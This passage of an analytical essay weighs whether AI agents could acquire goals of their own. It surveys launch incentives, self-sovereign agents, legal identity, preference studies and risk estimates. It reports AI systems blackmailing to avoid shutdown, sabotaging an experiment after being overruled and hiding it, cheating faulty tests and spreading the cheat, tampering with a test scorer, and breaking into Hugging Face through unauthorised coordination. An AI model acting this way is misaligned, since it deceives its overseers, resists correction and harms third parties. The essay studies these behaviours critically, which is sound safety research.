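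Employers manage this problem fairly well with people because they know roughly what people want. Wages, promotion and the threat of dismissal keep most employees honest. An owner who doesn't know what an AI agent wants has no such incentives to use.

Buyers would soon notice an agent that stole from them every week, so the market should remove the most obvious offenders. It does less to remove agents whose disloyalty stays hidden, and may even favour them. A company could therefore sell a machine that serves itself even though everyone involved wanted one that serves the customer.

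### The builder's gain and everyone's risk

A company has a reason to launch an agent it has doubts about, because it keeps most of the profit and bears only a small part of the danger. If companies held back every such agent, hidden disloyalty might not matter much.

Suppose a firm worth $500 billion can earn an extra $10 billion by launching a new system before it has finished testing. The early launch adds a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster that costs the world $100 trillion. The firm itself can lose at most the $500 billion it is worth. For simplicity, the table counts the firm's profit as society's whole gain.

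| | Firm | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from launching early | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Loss if disaster strikes | $500 billion | $100 trillion |
| Expected loss (0.1% of the line above) | $0.5 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected result | $9.5 billion gain | $90 billion loss |
| Risk at which launching stops paying | 2% | 0.01% |

Customers would also gain from an early launch, but their gains would have to exceed $90 billion to make it worthwhile for society. At any risk between 0.01 and 2 percent, the firm profits on average and society loses. The firm could therefore choose to launch early without ill will, even if it judged the danger correctly.

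The firm's owners would share in any loss, but this changes the result very little. A loss of $100 trillion, spread evenly over 8 billion people, is $12,500 each. If the firm had 10,000 owners, their combined share would be $125 million, and a 0.1 percent chance of losing that is an expected loss of $125,000. Extinction would be worse for them than any loss of money, but people knowingly take risks of this size. American loggers, for example, face roughly a 0.1 percent chance of dying at work each year.

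Competition makes waiting even less attractive. If a rival is about to launch a similar system, waiting might reduce the extra risk only from 0.1 to 0.09 percent. That would still save society $10 billion on average, but the firm would give up $10 billion in profit to reduce its own expected loss by $50 million. A rule that bound both companies would reduce the risk far more than one company waiting alone.

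Companies will also disagree about how large the risk is. If the true risk were 3 percent, a firm that estimated it correctly would wait. But if ten firms each estimated it, one might well arrive at 1 percent and launch. The most optimistic firm then makes the decision, and it may be mistaken.

All these figures are invented, and the result depends on the risk seeming small. A firm that believed it was taking a 10 percent chance of ruin would face an expected loss of $50 billion and would have good reason to stop. The calculation therefore explains why sensible people might launch a machine that is probably safe, but not why anyone would launch one they expected to turn against them.

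### People who would do it on purpose

Some people would regard a machine with goals of its own as an achievement, and those who see it as an heir have no reason to insist that it stay obedient. The roboticist Hans Moravec called such machines humanity's "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name and looked forward to their inheriting the world. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession by AI rather than fear it.

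Others have scientific reasons. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports the view that building complete, independent agents would help people understand human intelligence. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues that advocates fully autonomous AI.

Hobbyists may be harder to dissuade, because they don't answer to customers or shareholders. In *on the loose*, an essay in the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, an AI policy writer reports meeting people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release swarms of agents that nobody owns. Their reasons include performance art and a conviction that computation can never be unsafe because it is only mathematics. They could download a model rather than train one themselves.

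A release like this falls somewhere between misuse and a rogue agent. The person responsible intends the swarm to escape human control, but does not choose everything it does afterward and might be unable to stop it after changing their mind. The report that people have such intentions is only one writer's account of private conversations, but many thousands of people are able to do this and a single one would be enough.

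Companies make companions for the more ordinary reason that customers like them. Dennett predicted that caring for old people would be the main market for AI, and that companies would make their machines seem human because lonely people want more than help brushing their teeth. He disliked the prospect and thought such companions would be fakes in most ways that matter.

An AI companion needs only to seem to have wishes, so its maker has no need to give it real ones. But it may be hard to keep seeming to have wishes separate from having them. Suppose a company trains a companion to act as if it wants to spend time with its user, and the machine learns to discourage the user from going out with friends. It then has a goal, whether or not it feels lonely. The goal may suit the company for a while, because it keeps customers paying, but the company would not want a companion that resisted being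 replaced with a newer model.

### Agents that pay their own way

The most detailed plan for a machine that serves itself comes from people who warn about it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define such an agent as a lasting AI system that can obtain and spend the resources it needs to keep running, without continuing human help. They describe four levels:

1. The agent uses tools, but a human sponsor pays for its computers and can switch it off.
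2. It controls its own money and earns enough to cover its costs, but still depends on one computer provider.
3. It starts copies of itself with other providers, so that closing one account does not stop it.
4. It also revises its own methods and code when circumstances change.

At the second level, an agent's expected revenue over some period must at least equal its total cost, including computing, outside services, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model whose developer reports a running cost of about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and those costs would just break even. However, the figures come from different systems, and one good week is little evidence that an agent can keep covering its costs.

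At the third level, an agent survives by starting copies faster than people shut them down. If it started 11 copies a week and people shut down 10, the number running would grow by one a week. But every copy needs money for computing, which limits how fast such agents can spread.

Designers are already working towards the second level. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes payment systems that would let agents rent computing power and hire other agents, and treats dependence on a human sponsor as a limitation to overcome. In *From wallet to company*, the software company EigenCloud, describing its own product, claims to have built a cartoonist agent, Sovra, that is sovereign in this sense. Qu and colleagues think most existing examples depend on a single source of income, usually issuing a novelty cryptocurrency, and say that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. They also cite a 2025 test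 in which agents completed only 2.5 percent of realistic freelance jobs, although agents have become much more capable since.

It is less clear why a developer would want to make an agent fully independent. Qu and colleagues answer that platforms often suspend accounts or change their rules, so an agent that doesn't depend on any single platform earns more reliably. This is a good reason to make an agent independent of platforms, but not of its developer.

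The developer's profit and control depend on how the money is divided. If all the copies share one wallet with the developer, the developer profits and can stop them by withdrawing the funds. If each copy keeps what it needs and passes on part of the surplus, the developer still profits but has less control. If each copy keeps everything, the developer gets nothing. Qu and colleagues expect the first two arrangements to appear before the third because they make the developer money. A developer who wants only profit would therefore build agents that send money back, and would need some other motive, such as curiosity, to build fully independent ones.

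Even an agent that sends its earnings to its developer could become dangerous. Qu and colleagues consider only agents whose developers choose their final goal, such as surviving or earning revenue, and which never change it. An agent with such a goal may find that fraud or spam pays better than honest work because, according to *On the loose*, so many agents may compete for ordinary online jobs that the pay barely covers their running costs. If the developer then tried to shut it down, an agent built to survive would have a reason to resist and some of the means to do so.

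### Values that developers choose

The leading laboratories have a different reason to give a machine lasting motives. They think it may be safer. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution setting out the values and character it wants its Claude models to have. The company generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to relying on strict rules.

Anthropic considers the alternative of a model with no values of its own that cares only about following instructions. It accepts that such a model might be less likely to resist human control, but fears that if the model ever stopped caring about obedience, nothing else would keep it from doing harm. Parents might have a similar worry about a babysitter whose only reason for not hitting the children is that the parents forbade it. Anthropic also worries that training a model to be obedient and indifferent could have bad effects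 on the rest of its character. In its constitution for Claude, it also asks Claude, for now, to put not undermining human oversight ahead of its other ethical values.

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, took nearly the opposite view in his 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He argued that companies should avoid building machines that claim to have feelings or to want a life of their own, mainly because he worried that people would come to believe such machines were conscious and demand rights for them. McCarthy had the same worry, which is partly why the robots in his story look like giant metal spiders.

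Values that a developer chooses and endorses are not the machine's own interests in the sense that matters for rogue agents. But training could instill slightly different values, and those could be the machine's own, as when the game-playing program came to pursue keys as well as chests. A value meant to guide a model in every task is supposed to last, so a mistake in it may last too.

A model that only obeys has a different weakness, because it would also help a thief or people plotting a coup. Anthropic's reasoning therefore seems plausible, but a lot depends on whether a model still puts oversight first when its other values conflict with it.

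In November 2026 leaders of the AI industry argued publicly about how far people should trust machines' judgement. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

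People might hand decisions to a machine for what Dennett called "the very best of reasons", such as expecting it to serve people better than politicians do. This is different from building a machine that serves itself, but it would make any mistake in the machine's values much harder to correct.

### What holds builders back

Liability should make companies more careful, since a firm that must pay for the harm its agents do has a reason to prevent it. This works well for moderate harm, such as an agent emptying a customer's bank account, because a court can make the company repay the money. But liability is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, because a firm cannot pay more than it has. In the example of the early launch, the firm already stands to lose its entire value of $500 billion, so a law that made it liable for the full $100 trillion would not change its calculation.

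Courts could get around this by charging companies heavily for small accidents that could easily have been much worse, as the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed. A firm would then pay for a dangerous design while it still had money. But this works only if small accidents happen first. Qu and colleagues add that liability deters only people a court can find, and a court may not be able to find someone who releases an agent anonymously as an experiment.

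Customers' distrust is another restraint. Mitchell and colleagues noted in early 2025 that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that could make purchases by themselves, because an agent with access to a bank account could drain it. But by December 2026 OpenAI was selling personal agents that can buy things through their users' accounts, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Customers seem willing to accept a risk they can see, at least if the agent is useful enough. They have less influence over dangers that fall mostly on other people.

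Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build fully autonomous AI systems. They sort AI systems into five levels by how much the system controls. The levels range from programs in which the model's output has no effect on what the program does next to systems in which the model writes and runs new code beyond limits that people have set. They consider how each step up affects 14 values, such as privacy, accuracy and safety. Some benefits, including helpfulness and efficiency, grow with autonomy, but so do most of the risks. They find many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit at the highest level.

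In 1980, American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and it took people comparing different warning systems to discover the mistake.

The claim that risk grows as people give up control is convincing, but the claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is weaker, since buyers can save a lot of time and money by not approving each step. The analysis carefully sorts published claims but doesn't measure the risks, so it can't show how large they are. Its definition of full autonomy also concerns what a system can do, not whose ends it serves. Adewumi and colleagues come closer to the fear of rogue agents by defining full autonomy as the ability to develop one's own objectives without responsible human oversight. Buyers would lose very little if this were banned, since few of them want it, but inspectors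 would need some way to tell when a system had done it.

### Should agents have a legal identity?

Lawmakers also have to decide what to do with an agent that has no owner, or whose owner has lost control of it. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 that asks an AI system for a faster internet connection. The system makes 17 copies of itself. The copies consult agents from other companies, and together they route the household's traffic through a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can work out which one made the decision.

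Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", owned by people and run by AI agents. It could own property, make contracts and be taken to court. Every contract or payment would need a digital certificate, so that courts could trace it to the company and its human owners. They also expect the agents to obey the law out of self-interest, since fines would take away money the agents need for their goals. Instrumental convergence, usually a reason to fear machines, would then help people control them.

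Others would give ownerless agents some legal status. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that maritime courts can arrest and try a ship when its owner is hard to find, and suggests treating these agents similarly. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that lawmakers could choose an agent's rights and duties, as they do for corporations, without first deciding what kind of being it is.

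The main danger is that people would use such agents to avoid responsibility. An A-corp with $1 million could lose at most $1 million, however much damage it did, so its owners might risk other people's safety, as the firm in the early-launch example does. Qu and colleagues would therefore let courts seize an agent's funds while keeping the people who deployed it liable. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports on a bill from state representative Adrielle Camuel that would also prevent anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

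Fines would also stop working on an agent that expected to gain more by defying the courts than by obeying them. Legal identity is therefore most useful for controlling agents weaker than the state, but it could help them become richer and stronger.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a stricter system, in which nobody could register an agent that acts on its own behalf. An agent that lost contact with its owner would lose its credentials after a time, and every participating service would refuse to deal with it. *On the loose* opposes a complete ban, arguing that agents that cannot earn money legally would turn to crime. It would give ownerless agents permanent identity numbers, let the law-abiding ones trade, and freeze the assets of those that break the law.

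A strict registry would make self-serving agents less profitable and so give people less reason to build them. But it would work only if nearly every bank and computing company checked it. Some services already accept cryptocurrency for computing power, and a few that didn't check the registry could be enough to keep an unregistered agent running.

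## What present-day AI agents have done

When an AI agent does something its owner never wanted, it may have a goal of its own, but there are more ordinary explanations. Suppose a freight company's agent pays the same invoice twice. It may have misread a date. The company may have stated the task badly by telling it to pay every invoice on arrival, so it paid both copies when the supplier sent two. Or the prompt may have described a careless clerk, and the agent played the part.

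Three tests help to tell a goal from an error, a bad instruction or a role:

1. The behaviour persists when the task and the wording change. This follows Ward's criterion of agency.
2. It appears without a prompt that suggests it. An agent that protects itself after someone has told it to survive at all costs is following instructions.
3. It costs the machine something on its assigned task. If an agent does its job worse in order to get something else, the job cannot explain what it did.

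The third test is the hardest to pass, and a dangerous agent could fail it, because resisting shutdown may help the agent finish its assigned task. Failing it is therefore evidence against an unwanted final goal, but not against the use of unwanted means to reach an assigned goal.

### Do a model's choices fit a stable ranking?

A machine with lasting goals should at least prefer some things to others consistently. To test whether language models do, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which outcome in each pair they would prefer. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, because the order can affect the answer.

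They then looked for cycles, such as preferring a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to $100, and $100 to a parrot. Answering by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1 percent of sets.

The researchers also fitted a standard model of choice to the answers. It gives each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, since answers vary from one occasion to the next. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then:

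P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)]

Φ is the standard normal distribution, which turns a difference in value into a probability. If *x* is worth 1 unit more than *y* on average and both have a spread of 1, the formula predicts that a model will choose *x* about 76 percent of the time. The formula predicted the choices of large models better than those of small ones.

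Some of the resulting values were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less willing to accept a future in which their preferences had changed. But they tended to dislike outcomes in which an AI gained power by force. Mazeika and colleagues also say their results do not show that today's models actively resist changes to their values.

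These rankings persisted when the questions were rephrased or even translated, so they passed a weak form of the first test. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tried a stronger form. It had five models make the same kind of choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared the results with those from asking the question on its own.

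The overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean an identical order). But 60.8 percent of the outcomes moved significantly between at least two contexts, and the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

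A value that a model expresses in an essay but drops in a news article is hardly a lasting goal. However, the model may only have been adapting its text to what each kind of reader expects, and Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish this from a change in its preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several rankings fit a model's choices better than one does, which would also make it hard to say what the model as a whole prefers.

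It is also unclear whether the rankings affect anything a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven models had consistent rankings. They then asked the models for essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and told them that if an entry won a competition, the sponsor would pay for a certain outcome. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other AI models judged the entries without knowing which kind of outcome each entry was written for.

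Entries written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since entries written after a plea to try hard won 76.8 percent of the time. Entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries written for no cause. The models therefore responded to instructions and to obvious harm, but not to their own rankings. A model that does not work harder for an outcome it prefers seems unlikely to sacrifice its assigned task for one.

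The best evidence on the other side comes from *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 models had to choose between tasks and then do the one they chose. The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. When the models were free to write anything, 84 percent of the 400 essays they produced were contemplative, and memory was the most common subject. They also preferred questions that invited this kind of writing.

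Developers seem to have little reason to train a model to avoid tedious work, since many customers want to hand that work over. Wang and colleagues conclude that many of these preferences emerged without anyone intending them, and found that more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. Nothing in the prompt suggested that alphabetical order is dull, so the finding does fairly well on the second test. But it does not pass the third, because the researchers had offered the choice, so a model that took the shorter list was not neglecting its job.

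In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) similarly found that models make largely consistent choices about financial risk. Buchanan and Foster also trained one model to almost exactly the risk tolerance they wanted. Developers can therefore probably correct some unwanted preferences, at least once they know about them.

### Blackmail in an invented company

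In 2025 Anthropic published tests of what it called agentic misalignment. Models acted as assistants in fictional companies, where they could read and send email. In the best-known scenario, a model that was about to be shut down discovered that an employee was having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed the employee to avoid being shut down. Other scenarios tested whether a model would leak company secrets or let someone die.

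Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, but the scenario encouraged it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that Anthropic acknowledged putting the model under strong pressure and closing off other ways of reaching its goal. The result therefore does poorly on the second test. It also does poorly on the third, at least where a shutdown would have stopped the model from pursuing an assigned goal.

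In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic offer an explanation that makes the blackmail look a lot like role-play. They think the model treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. In a similar scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. When the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

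This is good evidence that the behaviour depended on the role the model inferred it was playing. An agent playing a blackmailer still sends real threats if it has access to a real mailbox. But the danger differs from that of an agent with lasting goals, because this agent may do serious harm in one conversation and carry no plan into the next.

The researchers also used this explanation to improve training. When they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Examples in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well with far less data.

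According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment tests. But a perfect score on a well-known test may not mean much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on similar scenarios and almost never resorted to blackmail, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike those in its training. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and espionage scenarios with models from several companies. The models mostly refused or hedged, and the paper concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

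### The lesson of the signing apes

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare such research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, which seemed to show that she could combine words to make new meanings. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. In his longest "sentence", Nim used 16 signs to ask repeatedly for an orange.

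They think that researchers who study "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, make the same mistakes. In their view, these researchers rely on anecdotes, often omit control conditions, rarely say what would count as evidence, and describe models as if they had human intentions. For example, people often repeat the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a visual puzzle for it, but they seldom add that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

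The most important criticism from Summerfield and colleagues is that some experiments use leading prompts. Experimenters tell a model to achieve its goal at all costs, then tell it to shut down, and report that it sometimes avoids shutdown. The critics compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert and then letting it learn that another is better. The model might switch between the two in the same way, and nobody would regard that as a threat to humanity. They also compare the model to an actor, who may play a gangster convincingly and still be honest offstage.

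One reply is that a model capable of scheming is dangerous whether or not it tends to scheme. The critics answer that the capability alone is a smaller risk, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That helps only if those people mean well. Another reply is that AI is advancing too fast for researchers to run every possible control before they publish. The critics partly accept this, but think that researchers have sacrificed too much rigour for speed.

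The comparison with an actor seems weaker for agents than for chatbots, because an agent may control something real, such as a bank account, rather than a prop. The criticism of method seems right, and some later studies have used better methods. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran each new scenario 20 times per model, so readers can see how often a model misbehaved as well as its worst behavior.

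In one of these scenarios, an agent at an AI laboratory had objected to an experiment because it might stop a model from saying it withdrew its consent, and the project leader had overruled the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. With so few runs, the true rate of hidden sabotage could be anywhere from about 34 to 74 percent. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised change once. The other ten models never did in 200 runs, although most sometimes interfered openly.

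Gemini's sabotage passes the third test because it ruined the job the agent was supposed to do. It does badly on the second because the scenario supplied both the objection and a history of conflict. The researchers had also adjusted the scenario while trying it on Gemini and one other model, but they found similar sabotage by Gemini in other settings.

It can be hard to decide whether an agent's values are its own. In a different scenario, a company founder wants to hide a payment to himself from investors. In one run GPT-5.5 helped him, which is ordinary misuse. In another it warned the investors, although he had told it to stop. Many people would approve of the warning, and GPT-5.5's developer might too. If the developer does approve, the agent disobeyed the founder but wasn't pursuing interests of its own.

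Lynch and colleagues also mention one anecdote about a real incident, rather than a test with an invented company and victim. A volunteer who maintains a popular piece of software rejected a contribution from an AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

### When a model suspects a test

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 5, and no model from another developer did so in more than 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its sabotage in 7 of the 12 runs where it raised this possibility (58 percent) and in 4 of the other 8 (50 percent). With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance, and a model can also suspect a test without writing it down.

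A model's suspicion that it is being tested could bias the results in either direction. The test would understate the danger if the model behaves better because it has learned that evaluators dislike blackmail, and overstate it if the model treats the scenario as fiction and goes along with the plot. Researchers can't correct for the bias unless they know which of these is happening.

Summerfield and colleagues warn against reading too much into some of the evidence that models recognise tests. In one study, models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations. A model may be able to do this without recognising when it is being tested itself, just as a program that sorts indoor photographs from outdoor ones does not detect whether its own computer is indoors.

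Some experiments are less vulnerable to the problem of a model suspecting that it is being tested. Wang and colleagues point out that a choice between two harmless tasks has no obviously right answer, so suspecting a test would not help a model pick the one that looks better. Ordinary programming work also avoids dramatic scenarios about affairs and shutdowns, though it does have rules that a model can break.

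### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave each agent a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code designed to pass the test. The instructions forbade cheating. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and registered the plans in advance. The results below come from several of these experiments.

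| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| No earlier work, but a sentence saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all such cheats | 34% |

The most alarming result is the rise in cheating from 7 to 94 percent. A company that tested its agents one at a time would think they rarely cheated, but could then find nearly all of them cheating when they worked in a team.

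But this behaviour does not look like the pursuit of a lasting goal. The first cheats depended largely on one sentence, which an agent could easily have read as permission. Of the 68 agents that worked alone and saw the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 team agents that did not see it. The share of GPT-4.1 agents that copied a cheat fell from 86 to 44 percent when a note acknowledged that the test was faulty. Labels and notes would not have had so much effect on an agent determined to cheat.

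The cheating habit only partly carried over to new tasks. Seventy percent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 percent. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on the second.

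Cheating also did not set the agents back on their assigned task, since it got their code accepted. But it was not inevitable, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so it is unclear how often such cheating would start on its own in a real company or whether it would spread in other kinds of work.

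### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI let three outside investigators study what the agents had done and why. The investigators worked at the company for a total of six days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or passwords and computers that the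 whole group could use. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

The break-in meets the second test better than the staged blackmail does. Nobody gave the agents a story about being shut down or suggested that they attack Hugging Face. But they were taking a cybersecurity test that involved breaking into systems, so the attack was close to what they were already doing. The behaviour also lasted. The investigators studied a seven-day period, and OpenAI says agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May.

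The third test gives a different answer, because the agents were trying to get a passing score. Some ended their own attempts early so that others could learn from the result. This was a real sacrifice for those agents, but it still served the aim of passing. There is no sign that they sought Hugging Face's data for any other purpose.

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its agents could solve certain problems. No reasonable reading of that task includes attacking another company, so a badly stated task doesn't fully explain what the agents did. They acquired goals that their makers would not have endorsed and pursued them for days. If a few days is long enough to count as lasting, the agents had interests of their own, although as far as anyone knows those interests were only a means to a test score.

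This fits the argument for instrumental convergence fairly well, since an agent with an ordinary final goal looked for information, computers and access because they would help it reach that goal. It also fits Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that training for success produces persistence, since the investigators called the internal model behind most of the attack "highly persistent".

The evidence about motives comes mainly from what the agents wrote while they worked, which does not always reveal what caused an action. OpenAI supplied the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and the investigators did not examine its safeguards. Still, this is much better evidence than a staged scenario, because the harm reached a real company, although the agents knew they were taking a test.

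Anthropic describes a milder version of the same pattern in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a limited group of customers. It does not believe the model has dangerous coherent goals, but has seen it take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying that its model lacks such goals, but less reason to invent reports of misaligned actions.

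A goal that depends on a task may be easier to remove than one an agent pursues for its own sake. The agent that set up the message board in July had decided that its task had no legitimate solution. If agents could report such a problem and still get credit, they would have less reason to cheat. A note about the faulty test similarly reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments.

But developers cannot foresee every impossible task, and some tasks have no natural end. The OpenAI agents had no further use for the scorer once they had passed, but an agent whose job is to keep a company's costs low could always use more money, more computers and fewer interruptions.

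## How probable the whole argument is

The agents that broke into Hugging Face acquired a goal that their makers would not have endorsed. Several other things would have to happen for machines to disempower humanity. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to estimate how likely they all are.

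The report concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make plans and carry them out. And they understand reasonably well what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith divides the argument that such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises:

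1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use.
4. Some of the systems that people use do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power.
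6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six numbers gives the probability that all the premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far | Final result if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
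| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some seek power and do great damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| 5. Humanity loses its power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The result is about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent.

He gives premise 3 a probability of 40 percent, even though he expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. A system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and people can limit what it is able to do. He also thinks ordinary testing would reveal many problems before anyone used the system.

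Premise 5 gets 40 percent because an expensive disaster need not end human power. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion, by one estimate he cites, and the country recovered.

### What the doubt about building is worth

If people were certain to build such machines, premises 1 and 2 would each have a probability of 100 percent, and the result would be 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10 percent. Carlsmith's doubt about whether people will build the machines therefore halves his estimate of the risk, and his doubts about what happens afterwards reduce it tenfold.

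Landgrebe and Smith, who think that human-level AI is mathematically impossible, would put premise 1 near zero, which would make the final result near zero too. But that position has become hard to defend now that AI agents solve famous problems in mathematics. Premise 2 also looks stronger than it did in 2021, because companies are already selling agents that act without approval. Raising both premises to 95 percent and leaving the other numbers unchanged gives a result of 8.9 percent.

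The later premises leave much more room for disagreement. Two people could both be certain that the machines will exist, and both accept 65 percent for premise 4 and 95 percent for premise 6. If one gives premises 3 and 5 a probability of 10 percent each and the other gives them 80 percent each, the first arrives at 0.6 percent for the whole argument and the second at 40 percent. Thorstad's point that a machine could want some power without wanting enough to disempower humanity is a reason to give premise 5 a low probability.

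Carlsmith's own revision probably involved these later premises. Certainty about the first two would have raised his estimate only to 9.9 percent, so to go above 10 percent he must have become more worried about the later ones, or about dangers outside the six premises.

The evidence on the later premises is mixed. *Loss of control*, a 2026 article by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, cites METR's finding in May of that year that no major AI company had reported clear evidence of its systems trying to undermine human control or seek long-term power. Agents broke into Hugging Face two months later, but they did it to get a passing score. One reason for doubting premise 4 is that early incidents may make people more careful, so the break-in could even reduce the risk if people respond to it.

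### Problems with multiplying premises

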